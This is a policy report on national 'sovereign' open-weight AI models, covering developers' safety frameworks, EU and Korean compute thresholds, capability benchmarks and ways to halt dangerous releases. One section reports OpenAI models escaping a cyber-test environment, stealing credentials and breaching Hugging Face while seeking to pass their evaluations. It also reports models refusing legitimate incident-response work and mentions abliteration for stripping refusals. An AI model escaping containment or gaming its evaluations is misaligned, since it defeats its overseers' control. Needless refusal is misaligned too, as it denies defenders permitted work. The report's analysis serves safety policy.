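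Yew and colleagues compare this with the oil industry in the twentieth-century Middle East. American and British companies obtained exclusive rights to oil-producing land and called this a partnership. The American company in Saudi Arabia named itself the Arabian American Oil Company. Governments later nationalized their oil, but many still depended on foreign expertise because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. Governments without people who could examine how the companies worked had little real authority over the industry they owned.

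A country can repeat this mistake by filling a national data center with foreign chips and training its engineers on one supplier's tools. Yew and colleagues note that using Nvidia's NeMo software in production requires a license that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research’s Sovereign AI LLM Index* (Einstein, 2026) reports the company's dominance among the models Counterpoint tracks. The leading developers in all five countries use Nvidia chips.

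The comparison with nationalized oil fields is less damaging to open weights than to other products sold as sovereign. An oil field still needs parts and foreign engineers after it is nationalized, but a downloaded model keeps working for as long as its owner has chips to run it. The comparison applies better to a cloud service that an American company operates in Europe through a local partnership. Yew and colleagues report that France's digital minister criticized such partnerships in 2025 as "sovereignty-washing".

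Counterpoint Research's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026) distinguishes truly sovereign models from those that are only nationally branded, and the first K2 Think arguably belonged in the second group. The history of oil suggests that a practical test of sovereignty is whether a country has the people to build the next version of a model itself. A government that only downloads Large 4 would fail this test. IFM, Upstage, Sarvam and the Swiss team have all trained models from scratch, so their countries would pass if they could still buy chips.

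## Which developers have published safety frameworks, and what the law requires

Five developers from these countries promised in May 2024 to publish a frontier safety framework. G42 and Naver did so. Samsung's published plan covers only AI that runs on devices, and the latest evidence shows no framework from Mistral or the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). European law may now require Mistral to have a framework, but the company can keep most of it confidential. South Korea's legal threshold is so high that the country's current models are unlikely to reach it, and India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have relied on voluntary principles or general laws.

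### What the signatories promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. The sixteen original signatories listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include Mistral, TII, G42, Naver and Samsung Electronics, but no Indian or Swiss organizations.

Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. Signatories could define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of the risk or by the safeguards around the model, as long as people could tell when a model had crossed it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies also promised to release details before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

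The commitments are voluntary, and nobody inspects signatories or penalizes them, so one that missed the deadline risked only its reputation. The deadline was tied to a summit in Paris. Naver published its framework eight months early, G42 published in the month of the summit, and Mistral, which is based in Paris, missed the deadline.

### Where each developer stands

| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Published framework | Date of evidence |
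|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Yes | None | June 2026 |
| TII (UAE) | Yes | None | December 2025 |
| G42 (UAE) | Yes | Yes, February 2025 | December 2025 |
| MBZUAI, maker of K2 (UAE) | No | None listed | December 2025 |
| Naver (South Korea) | Yes | Yes, June 2024, rewritten in July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | Yes | For on-device AI only | December 2025 |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage (South Korea) | No | None listed | December 2025 |
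| Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket (India) | No | None listed | December 2025 |
| ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS (Switzerland) | No | None listed | December 2025 |

*"None listed" means that the developer does not appear on METR's list of frameworks.*

Most of the table is based on METR's list as of December 2025. METR built the list around the Seoul signatories, so the list could omit a framework from a developer that never signed.

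The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026, and found that Mistral had signed in Seoul but had not published a framework. Mistral came last with an F, just behind DeepSeek. The institute is an American nonprofit that wants much tighter limits on advanced AI, and its index includes whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Mistral did neither. The overall grade therefore partly measures agreement with the institute, but the finding that Mistral had not published a framework does not depend on that agreement. Accounts of the Large 4 release in October and early November do not mention a framework either.

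TII could have published a safety framework in the past year. It could also argue that the commitments cover only frontier models, and that it stopped building them after Falcon 180B.

South Korea's government helped organize the Seoul commitments, but none of the three teams still in its national contest has signed them. The ministry launched the contest a year after the summit and could have lent chips only to teams with a safety framework.

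### Naver's framework before and after July 2026

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) covers two dangers: loss of control, in which AI systems severely disempower humanity, and misuse, such as using a model to develop biochemical weapons.

Naver planned to test its frontier models (the most capable ones that exist now or will exist within a few years) for loss-of-control risk every three months, or sooner if a model's performance had risen sixfold. Performance is hard to reduce to one number, so Naver suggested training compute as an indicator. But the framework has no capability thresholds in the usual sense. Naver did not name the tests or say what result would make it stop.

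For misuse, Naver sorted systems by their purpose and by how much they need safeguards:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release, then monitor | Hold back until further safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Release to authorized users only | Do not release |

The framework does not mention open weights. Read strictly, the table would rule them out, because it relies on monitoring and access controls. Yet Naver published the weights of HyperCLOVA X SEED Think for the national contest. The company could argue that watching for public reports of misuse counts as monitoring. Naver (2024) had already warned in a blog post that releasing frontier capabilities as open source makes indiscriminate use difficult to monitor.

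Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, dated July 7, 2026, covers services instead of models. Naver wants to protect users, the wider public and the businesses around its services from physical harm, economic loss and unjust discrimination. A service gets an impact assessment before launch if it operates in a sensitive field and could do serious harm. Naver's board makes the final decisions, and a safety center set up in March 2026 supports the teams that build the services. The framework no longer includes the quarterly tests, the sixfold trigger or the category for loss of control.

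Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, told a forum in Seoul that Naver expanded its framework because it now combines several models in products that tens of millions of people use, so it has to check more than whether each model is safe by itself (Lee So-hyun, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*). This is reasonable for a company that runs a search engine and a shopping agent, since most harm to its users will come from such products. But this approach leaves out published weights almost entirely, because when someone downloads a Naver model and runs it elsewhere, there is no Naver service to assess.

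In September 2026 Naver's consortium won the contract for the Korean cybersecurity model, half of which will be trained to attack computer systems. Under the 2024 table this would surely be a special-purpose system, so Naver could release it only to authorized users or not at all. Under the new version, the strictest checks apply in fields that Korean law treats as high-impact, such as healthcare and hiring. A tool for finding ways into computer systems does not obviously fall within any of those fields.

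Like Naver, other developers have loosened their promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached dangerous levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found the commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to tell afterward whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%, and a developer that copied the best practice among the twelve on every point would have scored 54%.

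Publishing a framework still has some value, because anyone can compare Naver's two versions and see what the company removed. If Mistral had made the same change to an internal document, nobody outside the company would know.

### Confidential frameworks and safety work without one

Outsiders can see only whether a developer has published a safety framework. A developer that hasn't may have a confidential one, or may do useful safety work without a framework.

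Mistral red-teamed Large 4 before release and has committed to principles for preventing child sexual abuse material, which it sets out in *Child abuse prevention*. In August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight moderation model described in SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). A company writes its rule as a plain question, and Shieldstral answers yes or no for each piece of text or image. This helps companies filter what their systems produce, but it doesn't prevent someone from running Large 4 privately without a filter.

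The developers of K2 and Apertus have also tested their models, though they have no framework. G42 has a detailed framework, but there is little public evidence of how it has applied it.

With a safety framework, a developer decides how much danger is too much before it judges its test results. The Apertus team had no such plan when it judged its own. Waiting until then to decide is unwise, because a team that has spent a year on a model wants to release it.

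Whether Mistral has a confidential framework is unclear. European law gives it a strong reason to have one if Large 4 is large enough.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including by offering it as a free download. It therefore covers K2 Horizon and Apertus as well as Mistral's models. Developers have to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

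Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights under a license that lets people freely use, change and share the model. The Apache license on K2 Horizon and Apertus should qualify. The license on Mistral's Large 4 probably does not, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licenses that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and Mistral requires one from companies that sell access to hosted models.

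Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic-risk model. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

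A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission. Mistral signed the whole code, while Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to obey the law in some other way.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only providers of systemic-risk models. They have to write a framework with measurable risk thresholds, and may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of adopting it.

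Signatories have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if made public. Mistral could therefore follow the Code without publishing the full framework it promised in Seoul. California, by contrast, requires developers to publish a framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

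Some of the Code's requirements fit open weights badly. Signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. Mistral can identify incidents on its own service from its records, but for copies running elsewhere it depends on news reports, researchers and users who choose to contact it. The duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them, and it never applies to a model less capable than one already available for download.

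These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Large 4 came out in October 2026, so it does not get this extra time.

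The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher one only when turnover exceeds €500 million. Mistral's revenue was below that in January 2026, so it would face a fine of at most €15 million, which would hurt the company but not threaten its survival. A recall order would be more serious for a closed model than for one whose weights are already public.

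### Whether Large 4 crosses the European line

Everything in the safety chapter depends on whether Large 4 is a systemic-risk model. A common rule of thumb gives a rough answer:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

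For Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This is reasonably close to the Swiss team's own figure of 6.7 × 10^24, and both are below the threshold.

Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so its training would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9)). Using the larger count of 52 billion active parameters lowers this to 32 trillion. IFM trained its larger K2 Horizon models on 15 to 22 trillion tokens. If Mistral used 22 trillion, training Large 4 took about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

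An estimate based on the hardware is higher. Mistral used 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips. If each can do at most 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and the training run averaged 35% of that, the cluster would do about 3.3 × 10^18 useful operations a second and reach 10^25 in 35 days. Franzen reports that training took roughly two months. At the same rate, 60 days would give about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, equivalent to nearly 59 trillion tokens.

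To stay below the threshold over 60 days, the chips would have had to average less than about 20% of their top speed. This is possible, because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently and the two months may include failed starts and smaller experiments. But the assumed top speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, and these chips can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The three weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview also count toward the total.

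Large 4 is therefore more likely than not above the threshold, but the estimate is too rough to be sure. Confirming it requires the actual total, which Mistral could give in its technical report. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of the EU line |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 7 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
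| K2 Horizon 32B | 4.6 × 10^24 | 46% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.7 × 10^25, if the hardware assumptions hold | 170% |

*Mostly pre-training only. The Large 4 figure is an estimate from chips and time, because the number of training tokens is unknown.*

The law also counts the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic data, which could matter for K2 Horizon. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so even if the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had generated all 10 trillion synthetic tokens in IFM's data, this would add only about 6.4 × 10^23 operations. The 32B model would still be well below the threshold.

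### The rules in the other four countries

South Korea has a similar law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. Its implementing decree sets the threshold for extra safety duties at 10^26 operations, ten times the European level. Developers above the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling accidents, and report the results to the science ministry, but they do not have to publish a framework.

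By the estimate above, even Large 4 would be far below the Korean threshold. The teams in the national contest could barely reach a tenth of it in a round. The planned frontier program could cross it, so the law may first apply to a Korean model whose weights stay closed. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $21,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. The ministry provides billions of dollars in chips, so it has more influence through its funding than through the law.

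In March 2024, India's IT ministry told companies to get its approval before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later, after startups and investors objected. India's voluntary guidelines of November 2025 leave enforcement to existing laws, such as those on data protection and online content.

Switzerland has no general AI law. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is mostly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also asked officials to draft a law by the end of 2026, and preferred sector-specific rules to a Swiss version of the EU's AI Act. The Apertus team follows the EU's rules largely because it wants Europeans to use the model. If Apertus 2.0 uses just 50% more computing than the first version, it will cross the EU's computing threshold and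 lose the open-source exemption.

The United Arab Emirates issued a charter of AI principles in 2024 but had not enacted a general AI law by the end of 2025. Its data protection law does not cover weapons or cyberattacks. A general AI law might change little, because the government can tell its developers what to do without one. But it can give and reverse such instructions in secret.

### Reasons for having no framework

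A developer of weak models can reasonably say that planning for catastrophe is premature. Sarvam's models are poor at programming, and TII now builds small models for regional use. These developers could write a very short framework, in which they name the results that would lead them to start serious testing and promise not to publish weights until the tests are done. METR has drafted an example for developers that have not reached the frontier.

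Mistral cannot use this excuse for a model that it markets for cybersecurity.

Another reason is a shortage of staff. A university team or a startup has few people to spare for policy documents, and has to hire specialists or find partners to test whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen. Writing a framework need not take long. METR (2025) offers an editable sample modeled on the EU Code, and two nonprofits helped G42 with its own. Testing is more of a burden, but national AI safety institutes could take it on for publicly funded models. Staffing should be less of an obstacle for Mistral, since Franzen reports that its science team has grown to roughly 300 people.

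The best excuse for not publishing a safety framework is that the law works better than a voluntary promise. The Commission can fine Mistral for violating the AI Act, but no one can fine a company for breaking a promise made in Seoul. If Mistral has given the AI Office a serious confidential framework, that may protect the public more than Naver's published one.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute rejected a similar argument from Chinese developers, calling complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity". That seems too harsh for Mistral, which has signed a demanding code. But the Commission can only check a plan after someone has written it, and it has had enforcement powers only since August. People who run Large 4 themselves also take over much of the responsibility for its safety, yet they cannot see a document that Mistral shares only with the Commission. The excuse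 also applies only where there is such a law, and Sarvam, IFM and the Swiss team do not have to show a severe-risk plan to anyone.

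## How close these models are to dangerous capabilities, and what could stop a release

In November 2026, the best model from the five countries, Mistral Large 4, was far behind the leading closed models in general ability, and behind several Chinese open-weight models. No public evidence suggests that releasing any of these countries' models was a serious mistake, but hardly anyone has tested them for the worst dangers. None of their developers has publicly held back a model's weights for safety reasons.

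### The five countries on one scale

The most useful common scale is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and factual knowledge. The company rebuilt the index on October 27, 2026, so older scores are not comparable. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, 60% of the tests now have private questions or secret answers. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points after the rebuild, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The pattern suggests that open developers had tuned their models to the public tests, though harder tasks may explain some of the drop.

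| Model | Country | Weights | Intelligence Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | Closed | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | United States | Closed | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Open | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Open | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Open | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Open | 26 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | United Arab Emirates | Open | 18 |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | Open | No score, perhaps about 20 |
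| Sarvam 105B | India | Open | No score, probably below 5 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | Open | No score |

*Scores from late October and November 2026. The Korean and Indian figures are estimates from older versions of the index.*

Fable 5.2 also ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. Of the five countries, only France and the UAE appear in Artificial Analysis' mid-November list of open models.

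Motif 3, the best Korean model, scored 47 in August. K2 Horizon had the same score in September and has since fallen to 18, and an equal fall would put Motif 3 at 18 too. Other scores lead to a similar estimate. Opper, a company that sells access to models, lists Motif 3 at 33.6 on the previous version of the index (*Motif 3*). *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) gives 38 for the Large 4 preview, apparently on that version. The preview then dropped 13 points, and an equal drop would leave Motif 3 at about 21. Motif is no longer in the national contest. The best open model from a team still in it, Upstage's Solar Open2, scored 10 points lower than Motif 3 in August, according to Edaily, a Korean business newspaper.

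Sarvam 105B had an intelligence score of 18 in April, when Mistral Small 4 had 27. Mistral Small 4 now scores 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, so Sarvam 105B would probably score even lower. The upgraded version of Sarvam 105B from November has no independent score. Apertus 70B ties for first place in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, with 89 out of 100, but has no current intelligence score. It would presumably score near the bottom too, since it trailed models from 2024.

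In late October, no downloadable model scored above 33. By November 17, the best score among them was 46, from the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and eighteen companies were hosting that model.

### What a general score leaves out

None of the index's nine tests measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a defended network. A very low score is still somewhat reassuring, because an attacker needs a model that can handle long technical tasks, but a mid-range score is a poor guide to these risks.

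In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 on the version of the index then in use. But on ExploitBench, which tests attempts to exploit hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, trained it to find vulnerabilities, but it became better at exploiting them than the company had intended. Mistral's last three weeks of training also made Large 4 much better at a coding-agent test but raised its index score by only one point.

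Cyberattack is the best measured of the severe dangers. Large 4 is among the best open models at finding, reproducing and patching flaws, but an attacker also has to turn a flaw into control of a machine. In July the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. GLM-5.3 then closed part of the gap, though Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0% in Z.ai's tests. None of the five countries' models appears to have a public ExploitBench result. Large 4 is the obvious one to test, because it beat Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on the Cyber Index.

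For biology, the only public test from the five countries seems to be a manual one by the Apertus team, which covered weapons made from household materials but not laboratory work. IFM excluded biology from its tests of K2 Horizon, and Mistral has published nothing on it. Evidence about Chinese models gives a rough idea of what open models can do. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or dual-use biology, which is research that could serve medicine or weapons. K2 Horizon scores lower than GLM-5.2 on most general tests, so it is probably less useful to a weapon maker. But IFM trained K2 Horizon on many biomedical papers, so it could know more biology than its coding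 scores suggest.

Autonomy is a model's ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision, perhaps by acquiring computing power, copying itself or evading attempts to stop it. OpenAI's models showed some of this ability when they broke into Hugging Face in July. They stole credentials and moved between the company's computer clusters over a weekend, taking many thousands of actions. None of the five countries' developers appears to have published a test for such behavior. The K2 team tested whether K2 Horizon obeys harmful instructions, not what it might do without them. Coding-agent tests roughly measure the skills involved, and Large 4 is well behind Mythos 5.1 on those tests. If a downloaded model did act this way, its developer could not switch it off.

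Some developers advertise safety results. LG AI Research claims particularly strong ones on the page for its latest contest model, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*. If LG's results mostly measure refusals, they apply only to the unmodified model.

### Why releases might continue past dangerous levels

Sovereign developers have reasons to keep publishing as their models improve, because governments, customers or contest judges reward them for openness. Few have said in advance what test result would stop a release. If their models keep getting better, one will eventually be dangerous to publish, and nobody can recall it afterward. Each release may also look only slightly riskier than the last, leaving no obvious place to stop.

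The claim about rewards is the weakest part of this argument. South Korea's contest favors openness, but the country's much larger frontier program may produce a closed model. Mistral has kept its best models closed before and could do so again if it had something more valuable to sell. Commercial or military interests might therefore end open releases before safety concerns do.

The claim about stopping points is much stronger. G42's security scale comes close to a rule against publishing dangerous weights, but it probably doesn't cover Falcon and may not cover K2. Naver removed its tests for loss of control when it rewrote its framework.

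None of the developers in the five cases has publicly withheld or delayed a model's weights for safety reasons. Mistral tested Large 4 for three weeks before publishing the weights, but it had announced the release in advance. It plans to reserve a less restricted cybersecurity variant for vetted customers, which is the closest any of the developers has come to withholding a model. The Apertus team looked for reasons to delay and found none. IFM released some K2 Horizon files late because they weren't ready.

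This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, since most of the models were not capable enough for a delay to matter. Large 4 is more informative because Mistral knew the model might help with real attacks and published it without saying what finding would have changed the decision.

On August 14, 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. However, Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, apparently while it was still holding back the full model. In October,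 Flash scored 50% on the Cyber Index and the full model scored 36%. The full model may have scored lower because it refused more often, but Z.ai does not seem to have delayed the version that attackers would find more useful.

### How much safety comes from being behind

Most sovereign models are far behind the frontier, but whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do, even if better ones exist. A developer that stays one year behind the frontier will have this year's best capabilities next year. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

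A model released after stronger ones is less useful for cyberattacks, because the stronger models may have already found many of the flaws it could exploit. Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to identify 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. If maintainers fix them, a weaker model released a year later will have fewer to exploit. Hospitals and small companies would benefit less, because they often install fixes late or never.

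The delay does much less to protect people against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing software. So a model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen would be nearly as dangerous if it came out a year after the first such model.

### What happens if everyone says one more release adds little

Developers can also argue that their release makes little difference because comparable Chinese weights are already public. This is a good defense of Large 4, and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November presumably strengthened it.

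A developer can argue that its release adds little risk only if someone else has already released a comparable model, so the argument can't justify the first release. In practice, developers will probably go slightly beyond what is public, since each wants a better model. Suppose each release is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one before it. Every developer could truthfully say it had added little, yet after fifteen releases the best public model would be more than twice as useful to an attacker. Chinese developers could cite Mistral's models in turn.

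Even a model no more capable than existing ones can add some risk if it is cheaper to run. Mistral says Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on coding-agent tests, which could lower costs for an attacker running thousands of tasks.

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. Attackers will choose whichever capable model is easiest to misuse, so one bad release can defeat everyone else's precautions. This argument supports Mistral's claim about a model that adds nothing new, but it also makes the first dangerous release much worse.

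A developer could avoid the gradual slide by comparing its model with the models that were public on a fixed date, or with an absolute capability threshold. It should also consider what happens if other developers stop releasing open weights. If Chinese companies close their best models, as Korea's science minister expects they might, a sovereign developer could be publishing the most capable open weights in the world.

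### Hugging Face and the need for models that don't refuse

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best example of defenders needing an open model. While OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities, the models escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers through a malicious dataset. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), they were looking for information that would help them pass OpenAI's evaluations.

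According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by an intruder. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which the AI providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A later account in Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

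Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on its own computers to reconstruct the attack, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

This case is strong evidence that defenders should have a capable model they control. Hugging Face advises them to have one vetted and ready before an incident, so that safeguards don't lock them out and sensitive data stays on their own machines. It also shows that closed weights are not enough to prevent an attack, since a closed developer's own models carried this one out.

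Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyze an attack log doesn't show that developers should publish ever stronger models, because GLM-5.2 was already public and was good enough for the job. Analyzing an attack also requires different skills from carrying one out, though they overlap. And the compliance with requests that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face also makes it useful to criminals, as SaferAI's test showed.

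If a model is too dangerous to publish, its developer could give vetted defenders private copies under contract. Some copies might leak, and small organizations would struggle to qualify. These drawbacks are real, but less serious than giving every attacker the same model. Hugging Face says its own experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

### The available brakes

| Brake | Who could apply it | Use so far | Main weakness |
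|---|---|---|---|
| Safety conditions on public computing | Funding ministries and public supercomputing centers | No known requirement to test for severe risks | Does not reach developers with their own chips |
| Testing before release | State AI safety institutes | Unnamed state authorities tested Large 4 | Usually voluntary, with no power to stop a release |
| Staged access | The developer | Mistral and Z.ai, for two to three weeks | The developer decides when it ends |
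| EU enforcement | European Commission | No public action over the five countries' models | Cannot recall copies |
| Buyers' requirements | Ministries, banks and hosting companies | Some buyers test models for their own use | Buyers have little reason to protect others |

The simplest way to stop a release in South Korea, India and Switzerland would be to attach conditions to public computing. Sarvam, for example, trained its two large models on chips from the IndiaAI Mission, which could have required tests for severe risks in return. Such conditions have to apply before publication. All four Korean teams released their newest models in July, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, but the ministry didn't announce the evaluation results until August 18. A team that failed a safety test in that evaluation could have lost its place, but its weights would already have been public. To prevent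 that, the ministry would need to require a test before release in the agreement under which it lends the chips. France cannot use this method with Mistral, which trains in its own data centers.

State institutes have the expertise that small developers lack, and they can examine secret results. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, recommends testing models before release for resistance to abliteration, a method of removing a model's refusals. It also says that people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. If so, an institute would learn more by removing the safeguards itself and measuring what the model can do.

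An executive order of June 2, 2026, directed US agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for testing their cyber abilities, according to CTC Sentinel. A country with a single national champion could run a similar review fairly cheaply, but the review would restrain the developer only if a bad result had consequences.

Developers have used staged access the most. Vetted testers can look for problems, and maintainers can fix vulnerable software before attackers get the weights. A two-week delay is long enough to fix some programs but not to update every machine that runs them. Delaying release until maintainers have fixed the worst flaws would provide much more protection than choosing a date in advance.

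The European Commission has stronger powers, including recall orders, but it would have to use them during a preview, before copies spread. It also needs to know that a model is coming and whether it exceeds the threshold. Large 4's 23-day preview was short for a regulator, though a strict deadline for submitting test results could make a preview of that length useful.

Buyers can act sooner because a champion needs their money. Orange Cyberdefense plans to test Large 4 in depth, and the French armed forces could require biological and cyber tests in their next contract. But a bank that finds a model reliable has little reason to care whether a criminal can download it too. CTC Sentinel suggests legal duties for companies that host models for others. These hosts could monitor requests and block dangerous ones, but an attacker could avoid them by running the model on a private server.

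### Why a state may not restrain its champion

A government that blocks its champion's release must explain why it spent public money on a model nobody can download. It may also own the developer or be its customer while regulating it. France used its influence in 2023 to weaken rules that would have covered Mistral, and India withdrew its approval requirement within two weeks when startups objected. If comparable Chinese models stay free, officials will also hear that a delay hurts only the domestic company.

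The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes it harder for a government to block a release, because a government that promised independence from foreign restrictions would be imposing one of its own. It could still keep the model for its ministries and trusted companies, but foreign users would lose access, and the developer might lose sales and prestige.

The government would bear those losses itself, whereas a cyberattack or an epidemic could do most of its damage in other countries. South Korea is a partial exception for cyberattacks, because North Korean hackers already target it.
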